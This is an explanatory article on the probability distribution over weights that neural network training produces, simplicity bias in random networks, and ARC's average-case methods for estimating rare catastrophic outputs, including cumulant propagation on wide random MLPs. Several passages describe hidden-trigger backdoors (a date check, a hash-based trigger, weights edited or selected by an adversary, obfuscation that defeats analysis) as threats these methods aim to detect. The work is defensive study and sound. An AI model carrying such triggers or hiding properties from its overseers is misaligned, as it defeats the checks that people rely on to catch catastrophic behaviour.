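# What is known about the distribution of weights that training produces

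## Training as a source of random networks

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. It starts from random values and usually runs through the training examples in random order, so two runs of the same program on the same data end with different weights. A training procedure therefore defines a probability distribution over networks, and each trained network is one draw from it.

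The distribution of weights that training produces matters particularly to AI safety because some methods for finding or ruling out hidden bad behaviour in a network have guarantees that cover only the typical or average network. Nobody knows how to prove those guarantees for every possible network. They therefore depend on what "typical" means and on what is known about networks that are typical in that sense. The word has at least five possible meanings, which are not equivalent even in a model with two weights.

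### From random bits to final weights

In the simplest kind of neural network, artificial neurons sit in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets in the training data. Squared loss, for instance, adds up the squares of the differences. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step, the program computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, which estimates the gradient from a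 small batch of examples at a time, so the order of the data affects the weights. Adam, a popular variant, adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

Gradient descent needs a starting point, and choosing one is called initialization. *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function* (Jesus, Antunes and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual practice, which is to draw each weight from a uniform or Gaussian distribution centred on zero and set the biases to zero or some other small constant. The spread of the distribution matters a good deal, though the choice between uniform and Gaussian seems to matter little. Standard schemes set the spread according to the sizes of the layers. One, named after Xavier Glorot, draws each weight between layers of m and n neurons uniformly from the interval between −√6/√(m+n) and +√6/√(m+n), which is roughly ±0.077 for two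 layers of 512 neurons. Another, named after Yann LeCun, gives each weight a variance of one divided by the number of inputs to its layer. The aim, according to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), is to keep the variance of the neurons' outputs the same throughout the network.

All these random choices come from a generator started from a single number, the seed. Everything else belongs to the recipe. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) includes in the recipe the architecture, the division of the data, the optimizer, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule, any penalty on large weights, the length of training and the rule for choosing which saved checkpoint to keep. A fixed recipe maps random bits to final weights. The trained-weight distribution assigns each region of weight space the probability of drawing bits that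 lead there.

That definition is hard to use because nobody has a formula for the resulting density in a network of practical size, and each sample requires a full training run. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, could do between ten thousand and a million runs per experiment because their networks and datasets were small. Das and colleagues used ten seeds per configuration. The developer of a large language model usually has only one sample.

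Details of the training recipe, such as the optimizer and the spread of the initial weights, can change the distribution a great deal, so specifying an architecture and the dataset it fits is not enough to determine the distribution. Das and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image classifier, and varied the spread of the initial weights by a factor of 25. Under plain SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, average accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest spread to 58.6% at the largest, although the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels at every spread. Under Adam, with the same data, learning rate and number of passes, accuracy varied by only 4.3 percentage points.

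### What "typical network" can mean

The initialization distribution is the simplest candidate and the only one with a convenient formula. A typical draw from it is an untrained network whose outputs are unrelated to any task.

Suppose someone repeatedly draws networks from the initialization distribution and keeps only the rare ones that fit the training data. Those networks follow the initialization distribution conditioned on fitting the data, which is a Bayesian posterior with the original distribution as the prior. Mingard and colleagues define this posterior for classifiers that make no errors on the training set. Sampling this way is infeasible in practice, but the posterior is attractive in theory because it doesn't depend on an optimizer. According to the volume hypothesis, training samples from something close to this posterior even though it uses an optimizer.

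The distribution of weights that one training recipe produces depends on the optimizer. Mingard and colleagues define the corresponding distribution over functions as the probability that a given optimizer, started from random weights, arrives at a particular function when it first reaches zero training errors. They compare this probability to the size of a basin of attraction, because a function is probable if many starting points lead to it.

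Models in public repositories form yet another population. They were trained with many different recipes, and they exclude the runs that developers examined and discarded. They also include families of models fine-tuned from the same base model, so they are not independent samples from any distribution.

In the last case, someone chooses the weights for a purpose. A person who wants to plant a behaviour that appears only on a secret trigger can edit an ordinary trained network or search for an unusual one. Weights chosen this way may not follow any meaningful distribution, and an average over random seeds does not by itself limit which weights the person picks.

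### Weights and functions

Each of these distributions over weights induces a distribution over functions, where a function is the input-output behaviour that the weights produce. A great many weight settings can compute the same function, so a function's probability is the total probability of all the settings that compute it.

Permutation symmetry is the standard example. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, each with its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. This is because the layer's contribution to the next one is a sum with one term per neuron, Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), and the order of the terms doesn't matter. Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of neuron j, aⱼ its outgoing weights and σ the activation. A plain layered network with hidden layers of n₁, …, n_L neurons has at least n₁! × … × n_L!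 such relabellings, a count that *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) credits to Robert Hecht-Nielsen's work of 1990. Jesus and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, which is tiny by present standards, and the number of equivalent versions of each has more than 2,300 digits.

The usual initialization draws all weights within a layer from the same distribution, so every ordering of a hidden layer's neurons is equally likely at the start. Gradient descent preserves this symmetry, because reordering the neurons before training reorders the trained neurons in the same way. All orderings of a trained network therefore have equal density in the distribution of trained weights. Averaged over seeds, the weights into any two neurons of a hidden layer are the same, and this average doesn't resemble a neuron in any actual network. Two networks can also be far apart in weight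 space and compute the same function, so researchers who compare separate runs first try to match up their neurons.

Some symmetries of a network's function are not symmetries of its weight distribution. Many networks use the activation ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the function unchanged, but a Gaussian initialization gives the rescaled network a different density from the original. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this rescaling among many other symmetries, including one in the attention layers of language models. There, two weight matrices enter only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix can be offset by multiplying the other by its inverse.

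Mingard and colleagues define a function by the labels that a network assigns to a fixed set of training and test images, which makes it possible to count functions. Two networks that agree on all those images count as the same function even if they differ on other inputs, so this definition would miss a hidden behaviour whose rare trigger is not among the images.

### A model with two weights

Several of these distributions can be calculated exactly in one simple case. The model has weights w = (w₁, w₂), and its output for an input x is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is x = (1, 2) with target 5, so every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the example perfectly. The initial weights w₀ are drawn from N(0, s²I), which means that the two weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation s.

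The loss ½(w·x − 5)² has gradient (w·x − 5)x, which is always a multiple of x, so gradient descent can move the weights only parallel to x = (1, 2). Each step with learning rate η multiplies the error w·x − 5 by 1 − 5η, because x·x = 5, so the error converges to zero for any η between 0 and 2/5. The component of the weights perpendicular to x, in the direction (2, −1), keeps its initial value. For example, a run that starts at (0.6, −0.2) converges to (1.56, 1.72), and 2w₁ − w₂ is 1.4 at both points.

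For a general starting point the limit is

w∞ = w₀ + x(5 − w₀·x)/5 = (1, 2) + (I − xxᵀ/5)w₀.

The matrix I − xxᵀ/5 removes the part of a vector along x and keeps the rest. Since w₀ is Gaussian and the formula is linear in it, the trained weights are also Gaussian, with mean (1, 2) and covariance s²(I − xxᵀ/5). The distribution lies entirely on the line of perfect fits. It is centred on (1, 2), the point on the line nearest the origin, and has standard deviation s along the line.

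The same thing happens with more weights and more data, as long as the model is linear in its weights and has more weights than examples. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) gives the general formula: gradient descent converges to the smallest solution plus the part of the initial weights that the data do not constrain. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves that SGD with small enough steps converges to the exact fit closest to the starting point. The order of the data therefore doesn't affect the result, and in this setting all the randomness comes from initialization.

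Instead of running gradient descent, we can condition w₀ on w₀·x = 5, which means keeping only the draws that satisfy this equation (strictly, those within a small tolerance of 5, in the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero). Matheron's update rule, which *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues, 2020) states and proves, gives the distribution of these draws. If a and b are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, then a conditioned on b = β has the same distribution as a + Σ_ab Σ_bb⁻¹(β − b), where Σ_ab is the covariance of a with b and Σ_bb is the variance of b. Here a = w₀, b = w₀·x and β = 5. The covariance is s²x and the variance is 5s², so the conditioned weights have the same distribution as w₀ + x(5 − w₀·x)/5.

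This is the same formula that gradient descent gives, so the posterior and the distribution of trained weights are identical. They match because conditioning fixes the part of w₀ along x without giving any information about the perpendicular part, which is independent of it, and gradient descent corrects only the part along x.

The other meanings of "typical" give different results in this example. The initialization distribution gives the line of perfect fits probability zero. An interested party can choose any point on the line, such as (101, −48), and those weights output 250 on the new input (2, −1). On the same input, weights from the training recipe output a Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation √5·s, about 2.2 if s = 1. The training example does not affect the output on this input, which depends only on initialization for the trained weights and only on the party's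 choice for the chosen ones.

### Where real networks depart from the example

The agreement between training and conditioning depends on several features of the example, and practical recipes lack most of them.

The match depends partly on the two initial weights having equal variance. If w₁ starts with variance 4s² while w₂ keeps s², gradient descent still gives a distribution centred on (1, 2), but conditioning gives one centred on (2.5, 1.25), because large values of w₁ are now more likely. Making the step sizes proportional to the initial variances would restore the match. Real initialization schemes give different variances to layers of different sizes, and Adam sets its step sizes from the gradients, so there is no reason to expect this proportionality in practice.

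Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, has a more drastic effect. With (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) added to the loss, gradient descent converges to 5x/(5 + λ) from every starting point. The trained-weight distribution therefore shrinks to a single point, while the conditioned distribution still stretches along the line. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) describes a known way to correct the mismatch for linear models with noisy data, using two steps that ordinary training omits. The method adds random noise to the targets and penalizes distance from the random starting weights instead of from zero.

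A network's output is also nonlinear in its weights, because weights in one layer multiply the results of weights in another. Das and colleagues analyse the smallest model with this property, in which two weights a and b give the output abx. Gradient descent with very small steps leaves a² − b² unchanged in this model. With x = 1, a target of 1 and an initial standard deviation of 0.1, training produces weights whose difference a − b has a standard deviation of about 0.01. Conditioning the initialization on ab = 1 makes that standard deviation about ten times as large. All the networks in both cases compute the same function, so comparing their behaviour would not distinguish the two distributions.

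In larger networks, training and the posterior can also give different distributions of functions. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that as the hidden layers widen without limit, the output becomes a linear function of the change in the weights, so a formula much like the one for two weights applies. The trained output on a new input equals the initial output plus a correction for the initial errors on the training data. Matheron's rule computes this correction from the covariances of the initial outputs, while gradient descent uses coefficients that depend on how strongly each pair of inputs shares its gradients. If only the last layer trains, the two sets of coefficients agree and the trained network is an exact draw from the posterior. If all layers train, the coefficients generally differ, and the distribution of trained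 outputs is still Gaussian but is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. According to He and colleagues, the difference arises because the earlier layers take part in the correction but do not contribute matching variance to the initial outputs. Adding a fixed random function with the missing variance to each network makes the trained network a posterior draw again, in the limit of infinite width.

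Such limits describe a finite network better the closer its weights stay to their initial values during training. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* proves that, for a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a smooth activation, trained with a small learning rate, the weights move a total distance of at most a constant divided by √n with high probability. Jesus and colleagues made the effect visible by setting some of the weights between two hidden layers to zero before training, so that the remaining ones formed the letter "a". In a network with 512 neurons per hidden layer, the letter was still legible after 1,000 passes through a dataset of handwritten symbols. With 256 neurons per layer it faded, and the largest changes came when training became unstable and the loss rose sharply.

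Well-tuned recipes behave less like the two-weight model. In the ResNet-9 experiments, SGD with a larger learning rate, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered training images reached 94.2% accuracy, and the spread of the initial weights had no measurable effect on that accuracy. But Das and colleagues varied only that spread, and a recipe can have the same average accuracy for every initial spread while still producing different networks from different seeds.

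## Average-case safety claims and the assumptions they make about weights

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a trained network will do something catastrophic. Let θ be the network's weights, and let p(θ) be the probability that its output is catastrophic on a random input from some distribution. A worst-case claim about a method for estimating p(θ) bounds the error for every possible θ, while an average-case claim bounds only the average error over networks drawn from a stated distribution. A method with only an average-case claim may be badly wrong about some networks that are improbable under that distribution.

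### Why sampling inputs misses rare failures

The usual way to estimate p(θ) is to run the network on N random inputs and take the fraction that cause a catastrophe. The expected squared error is p(1 − p)/N for any weights, even maliciously chosen ones, because only the inputs are random. Sampling therefore supports a worst-case claim over weights.

That bound is of little use when failures are very rare. A network that fails with probability p passes N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. If the network passes a billion tests, the developer can rule out only failure rates above about three in a billion, at 95% confidence.

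Smaller rates matter because a change in the inputs can make a rare event common. Hilton gave an example in *Low probability estimation* (2025), a talk on research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. A model checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, and misbehaves only if it is. Ordinary test inputs would not reveal the misbehavior. Testers could put later dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice the inconsistencies. A cryptographic trigger is harder to test for, because a model can quickly check whether its input hashes to a long string of zeros, while a tester may have no feasible way to find such an input.

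Someone who can look inside the network may need fewer samples to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating them separately takes roughly three million samples instead of 10¹⁸. This calculation relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

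Methods of this kind have not yet done better than the best alternatives on language models. Hilton described tests on small transformers with one to four layers, where the "catastrophe" was the model giving a particular word-piece the highest score. The probability of this was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method was limited to about 100,000 runs. The best method that used the network's internals split each final-layer activation into two parts, assumed that the parts were independent and recombined them in all possible pairs. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more common and then corrects for the change. Importance sampling depends on finding such inputs, which is impossible in the hash example.

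A formal proof about the weights would give a worst-case claim without any sampling. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this is unworkable for large networks. The proof has to bound every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and the accumulated bounds become too loose to be useful. Proving that something lacks structure is also generally hard. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though one in ten is the obvious estimate. ARC proposes making similar estimates about networks, assuming no structure until someone points some out. Such an estimate can be good for typical random weights but wrong for weights with unnoticed structure.

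### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a "mechanistic" method can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computation. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but in June 2026 it described its working rule as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

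For instance, suppose a simple structural argument puts the average of a function of n-bit strings at zero, but the function outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because the structural argument gives no reason to expect similar outputs on the other inputs. The sampler's estimate is very probably right. ARC replies that the function must then have some structure that makes it output 1, and that a short explanation of this structure would let the mechanistic estimator reach the same answer.

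The principle divides the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. For weights θ, let μ(θ, c) and V(θ, c) be the mean and variance of the output over random x. An estimator G receives the weights, the context, a tolerance ε and an explanation, which is a string of bits that a human need not understand. Sampling at tolerance ε runs the network 1/ε² times and has an expected squared error of ε²V. G may take as long as sampling does, up to a constant factor.

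In the version that covers every weight setting, each architecture has a single estimator G, and for every θ there is some explanation, at most a constant times as long as θ, with which

E_c[(G − μ(θ, c))²] ≤ ε² · E_c[V(θ, c)].

The error is averaged over contexts but not over weights, so this is a worst-case claim about networks, though it depends on someone supplying the right explanation. Using many contexts prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer, because the same explanation has to work for a question chosen at random from many. Since the error is an average, G may still fail on particular contexts.

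An explanation that exists is no help if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. A training algorithm T turns a seed s into weights T(s), and an explaining algorithm, which has the same seed and takes at most a constant factor longer, produces the explanation. The requirement becomes

E_{c,s}[(G − μ(T(s), c))²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[V(T(s), c)].

The error is now an average over contexts and seeds. If T is an ordinary training recipe, the weights T(s) follow its trained-weight distribution, so this version is the most directly relevant to a deployed model. It allows large errors on rare seeds. Suppose there is no context, the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the average variance is 0.001, and ε² is 10⁻⁶. The average squared error can then be as large as 10⁻⁹. If one seed in 100,000 produces a network that fails on 1% of inputs, an estimator can report zero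 for those networks and stay within that limit, provided its other errors are negligible.

ARC conjectures that the inequality holds for every training algorithm T, even one that searches for weights with an unusual property, because the explaining algorithm can observe the search. If both algorithms have unlimited computation, T can pick the worst possible weights, so the conjecture again becomes a claim about every θ.

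The weakest version drops the explanation and takes the weights at random:

E_θ[(G − μ(θ))²] ≤ ε² · E_θ[V(θ)].

This claim concerns the error averaged over networks drawn from the initialization distribution. It follows from the general statement if the weights are treated as the context, or if T does no training and returns random weights. ARC has proved it for one kind of network.

### Estimating the output of a wide random network

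The proof is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). The paper considers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks, with n neurons in the input, the output and each of the L hidden layers. The networks have no biases, and every weight is an independent draw from N(0, 2/n), a standard initialization for ReLU networks. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over all inputs, given its weights. The paper averages over weights only when scoring the estimates.

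Sampling needs 1/ε² runs for a mean squared error of order ε². One run takes about n² operations per layer, so the total number of operations is of order n²/ε² at fixed depth.

The alternative, cumulant propagation, tracks summary statistics of the neurons' values, called cumulants, from layer to layer without running the network on any input. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

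At the input, every mean is zero, every variance is one and all other cumulants are zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes the means μ to Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ to WΣWᵀ, and higher cumulants follow a similar rule. This step is exact. In the first hidden layer, the input to neuron i has mean zero and variance vᵢ, which is the sum of the neuron's squared incoming weights and is close to 2.

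The activation function is harder to handle. The sum that enters a neuron has many terms with independent random weights, so its distribution over inputs should be close to Gaussian, and the average of ReLU over a Gaussian has a simple formula. For mean zero and variance vᵢ, it is √(vᵢ/2π), or about 0.56 when vᵢ is 2. The next weight matrix combines these averages with random signs, so each neuron in the second layer has its own positive or negative mean, typically about 0.8 in size. The calculation is exact up to this point, and it would be complete for a network with one hidden layer. With more layers, the inputs to later activations are only approximately Gaussian, so the method also has to track how their distributions differ from a Gaussian.

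Tracking covariances requires a further approximation. For two different neurons, the simplest version multiplies their covariance before ReLU by each neuron's probability of being positive. This works because the covariance between different neurons is small, of order 1/√n, and the omitted terms are smaller still. A neuron's own variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm calculates variances separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this special treatment, along with a related correction, the error stopped falling with width.

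Tracking cumulants up to order K brings the mean squared error down to order 1/nᴷ. The number of cumulants grows quickly with K, since n neurons have about n³ third-order cumulants. For K of 3 or more, a compressed representation saves a factor of n without changing the answer. With it, the method provably achieves a mean squared error of order ε² using computation of order n/ε², which is less than sampling requires by a factor of the width.

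The theorem assumes that the depth stays fixed while the width n grows and that the activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU. It also requires the tolerance ε² to be at most of order 1/n² but no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n. Ignoring constants, the required accuracy at width 256 is at least that of 65,536 samples. The theorem gives no guarantee at any particular width, so the evidence for realistic sizes and for ReLU comes from experiments.

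Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five random seeds per configuration. They took the average of about 17 billion samples as the true answer. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm generally needed 10 to 100 times fewer arithmetic operations than sampling for the same error, and in some cases over 100 times fewer. These versions outperformed sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its samples more evenly than chance would, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 10 at most.

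The test for rare events used a threshold as the last activation, which outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. The algorithm was run with K = 3 on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, and used about as much compute as 5,695 samples. Sampling with that much compute is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million. It was more accurate than the other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

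These rare events are much milder than a hidden trigger. Each is an unusually large sum of many small random contributions, and a few cumulants describe the tail of such a sum quite well. Nobody had arranged the weights so that one particular combination of inputs would set off a different behaviour.

The method's main weakness is that it becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. The error of sampling does not grow with depth, and at width 256 with eight hidden layers, sampling did better than the versions with K = 4. ARC acknowledged in 2026 that its methods "break down as the depth grows" and launched a public contest to find better ones, starting with eight layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the next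 round kept the width at 256 and raised the number of layers to 32, with enough compute for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of each network.

The algorithms save arithmetic, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the paper, says they often still take longer to run than sampling, though they were faster with two hidden layers. Most of their running time went on a small share of the operations, written in plain Python. The operation counts also leave out some redundant work that better software could avoid. Faster code might therefore fix the running time, but fixing the growth of error with depth requires a better algorithm.

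ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, in which each step of training would be an inductive step. The proof of the result assumes that the weights are independent, with mean zero and a known variance, and training removes the independence.

### Five assumptions about a deployed model

An average-case claim is about a distribution of networks, so to apply it to the one network a developer deploys, a defender has to assume something about where that network's weights came from. Five assumptions would be particularly useful, and an argument may need several of them.

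The most basic assumption is that the deployed network is a random draw from the networks a known training recipe produces. The average is then over a definite distribution, and it limits how often the method can go wrong. If the average squared error over the recipe's networks is e, at most one network in a hundred can have a squared error above 100e. A defender who knows the recipe can also train more networks with new seeds and analyze them. The "train and explain" version requires more, because its explaining algorithm needs the seed of the actual run and may use as much compute as the training did. For a model of unknown origin, it isn't clear which distribution to average over.

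It would also help if networks drawn from the recipe behaved alike. An average failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every network fails on one input in a thousand, or that one network in a thousand fails on every input and the rest never fail. The difference matters to someone about to deploy a single network. If the networks do behave alike in the relevant respect, a defender can study a few of them closely and apply the findings to the one in use.

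Another possible assumption is that the trained weights look random given a short description of them. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part, which training selected for low loss, plus a random part. In ARC's version, the description is an explanation that specifies a more structured distribution, and the trained weights look like an ordinary draw from it. Methods for random networks might then work with this distribution in place of the original one. If random weights would almost never produce a hidden behaviour, that behaviour would have to show up in the description, where an algorithm could take account of it.

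ARC uses a small logic circuit to illustrate how much a description can explain. The circuit has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. There are 256 possible inputs, so with no explanation the result carries 256 bits of surprise. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and reduces the total to about 107. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other half, and stating that takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. ARC built the circuit this way, so it knew there was no further pattern to find. Nobody knows that about a trained network, and ARC doubts that its compression idea works quite as stated. For example, if a model began by computing a hard-to-invert function of its own weights, the useful description might be of that function's output rather than of the weights.

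A defender who has trained several networks and found nothing wrong would like to assume that bad networks are as rare as those runs suggest, but the runs alone are weak evidence. Ten clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only recipes that produce a bad network more than 26% of the time, and a single clean run rules out only rates above 95%. Sampling inputs has the same limitation, but here each sample requires a full training run. To support a stronger claim, the defender has to extrapolate from the ordinary variation between runs to cases that no run has shown. Such extrapolation is risky even for the inputs of a single network. In Hilton's language-model experiments, a Gaussian that matched the bulk of the model's output scores did not describe the tails well.

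Finally, the defender may have to assume that nobody picked the weights for a hidden property, because selection can make a rare property more likely. If someone trains m networks and keeps the one they like best, a property that appears in a fraction q of draws can appear in the chosen network with probability up to about mq. With a thousand runs, a one-in-a-million property can have up to about a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing. Someone who edits the weights directly isn't subject to this limit.

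If nobody selected the weights, the defender can rely on averages over seeds without considering an adversary. ARC's "train and explain" version allows for selection, but only because the explaining algorithm observes how it happened and the estimator uses the resulting explanation without checking it. ARC says an estimator that had to check the explanation would take longer by a factor of the length of θ, which is at least a billion for a model with a billion weights. Cryptographic obfuscation might hide a property from every efficient analysis of the finished weights, which is one reason ARC wants to monitor training while it happens.

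## What random weights compute before any training

Untrained networks are the easiest to study, because sampling a new one only requires drawing new random weights. ARC's guarantee for wide random networks also applies to them. In common architectures, random weights have a high probability of computing one of a few simple functions.

### Why some functions are more probable than others

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes each weight setting to the function the network computes with those weights. Some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others.

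Even a single neuron with random weights computes some functions more often than others. Let its inputs x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let it output TRUE if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, where w₁, w₂ and b are independent standard Gaussians. Four possible inputs give 16 possible functions, so a uniform choice would give each one a probability of 6.25%. The neuron outputs TRUE on all four inputs with probability 27.7%, because a large positive b is usually enough. It computes AND, which is TRUE only if both inputs are 1, with probability 1.5%, because b + w₁ and b + w₂ must both be negative while b + w₁ + w₂ is positive. It never computes XOR, which is TRUE if exactly one input is 1, because no values of w₁, w₂ and b produce it.

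Valle Pérez and colleagues ran a larger version of this calculation by sampling. Their network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and a single true-or-false output. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network could express almost all of them. If random weights were equally likely to produce any of these functions, ten billion random weight settings would almost certainly all give different ones.

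Some functions came up repeatedly. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared about once in 89 draws. If this pattern holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can directly show only about ten. Switching between Gaussian and uniform weights, or changing their variance, made very little difference.

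Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and measured its complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which gives low values to strings with repeating patterns. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. The same relationship appeared in a four-layer image classifier labelling 1,000 photographs, though with a different measure of complexity and estimated probabilities.

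### A limit on the probability of complex functions

The proposed relationship between probability and complexity is

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of f's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs f. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers estimate it with a compression-based measure. The constants a > 0 and b depend on the architecture but not on f.

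Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived this bound for a broad class of input–output maps, including RNA folding and a model of financial trading. Their proof encodes each output according to its probability. A short program that is given the map and the size of its input space can run the map on every input and list each output with its probability. A standard code then assigns an output of probability P a codeword of about log₂(1/P) + 1 bits. For example, an output with probability 1/1,024 gets a codeword of about 11 bits, so its complexity, given the map, can't exceed about 11 bits plus the fixed length of the program. An output that needs a much longer description must therefore be rarer.

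This reasoning limits complexity only relative to the map, so the map must be simple compared with its outputs. When Dingle and colleagues used a map built from a matrix of random numbers, a few outputs were much more probable than the rest, but they were not especially simple. A neural network architecture is simple enough because it has a short description. The last step, replacing the true complexity with a computable estimate, has no general proof. It fails for outputs such as the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a compression algorithm treats as random.

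The bound also does not prove that a map favours simple outputs, because a map that makes all outputs equally likely satisfies it too. The evidence that neural networks have a strong simplicity bias comes from sampling them.

Simple functions can also be improbable. On a universal computer running random programs, every simple output has a high probability because a short program generates it. A neural network can't run arbitrary programs, so this guarantee doesn't apply. XOR, for instance, has a very short description but zero probability in the single neuron.

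In *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) found simple but improbable outputs in nearly every map they examined. They also tested how well complexity alone predicts which of two outputs is more probable. In four maps, the prediction was right 78% to 82% of the time when random inputs generated the two outputs, and 63% to 80% of the time when they picked the outputs uniformly from those they had observed. The prediction is more accurate with random inputs because these mostly produce outputs near the bound. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), outputs far below the bound may be numerous, but their combined probability is small.

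The bound can therefore serve as evidence that a particular complicated function is rare among random networks, but it gives no estimate of how common a particular simple function is.

### Weight scale and architecture

Even if each complex function is rare, complex functions can be common as a group, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If P(f) is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the bias is slightly weaker, with P(f) proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the total probability grows about a thousandfold for every 100 bits of added complexity.

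In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested how much this balance matters by changing the strength of the bias. They used the same seven-input task, but with a network that had ten layers of 40 neurons and the tanh activation, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Increasing the spread of the weights puts such a network in a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

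At the smallest plotted spread of weights, each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. With weights eight times as large, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that most random draws produced one.

The difference persisted after training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained each network from 1,000 random starting points until it fitted 64 of the 128 input combinations, then tested it on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the network with large initial weights made many more errors. Both networks did poorly on very complex targets. Picking a function uniformly at random from the 2⁶⁴ that fit the training data would have done no better than chance. On two standard image datasets, larger initial weights and greater depth also increased the error on new images. In general,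 how much of the initial bias survives depends on the training recipe.

The weight scale had almost no effect on ReLU networks. If such a network has no biases, multiplying all its weights by a positive constant only multiplies its output by a positive number, so every TRUE-or-FALSE answer stays the same.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested the effects of more network components. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a regular grid of inputs and measured how rapidly the output varied and how well it compressed. Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight scale. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight scale. Layer normalization, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and variance, removed the effect of weight scale. Residual connections, which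 add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low even in deep networks. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. The number of neurons per layer made no difference.

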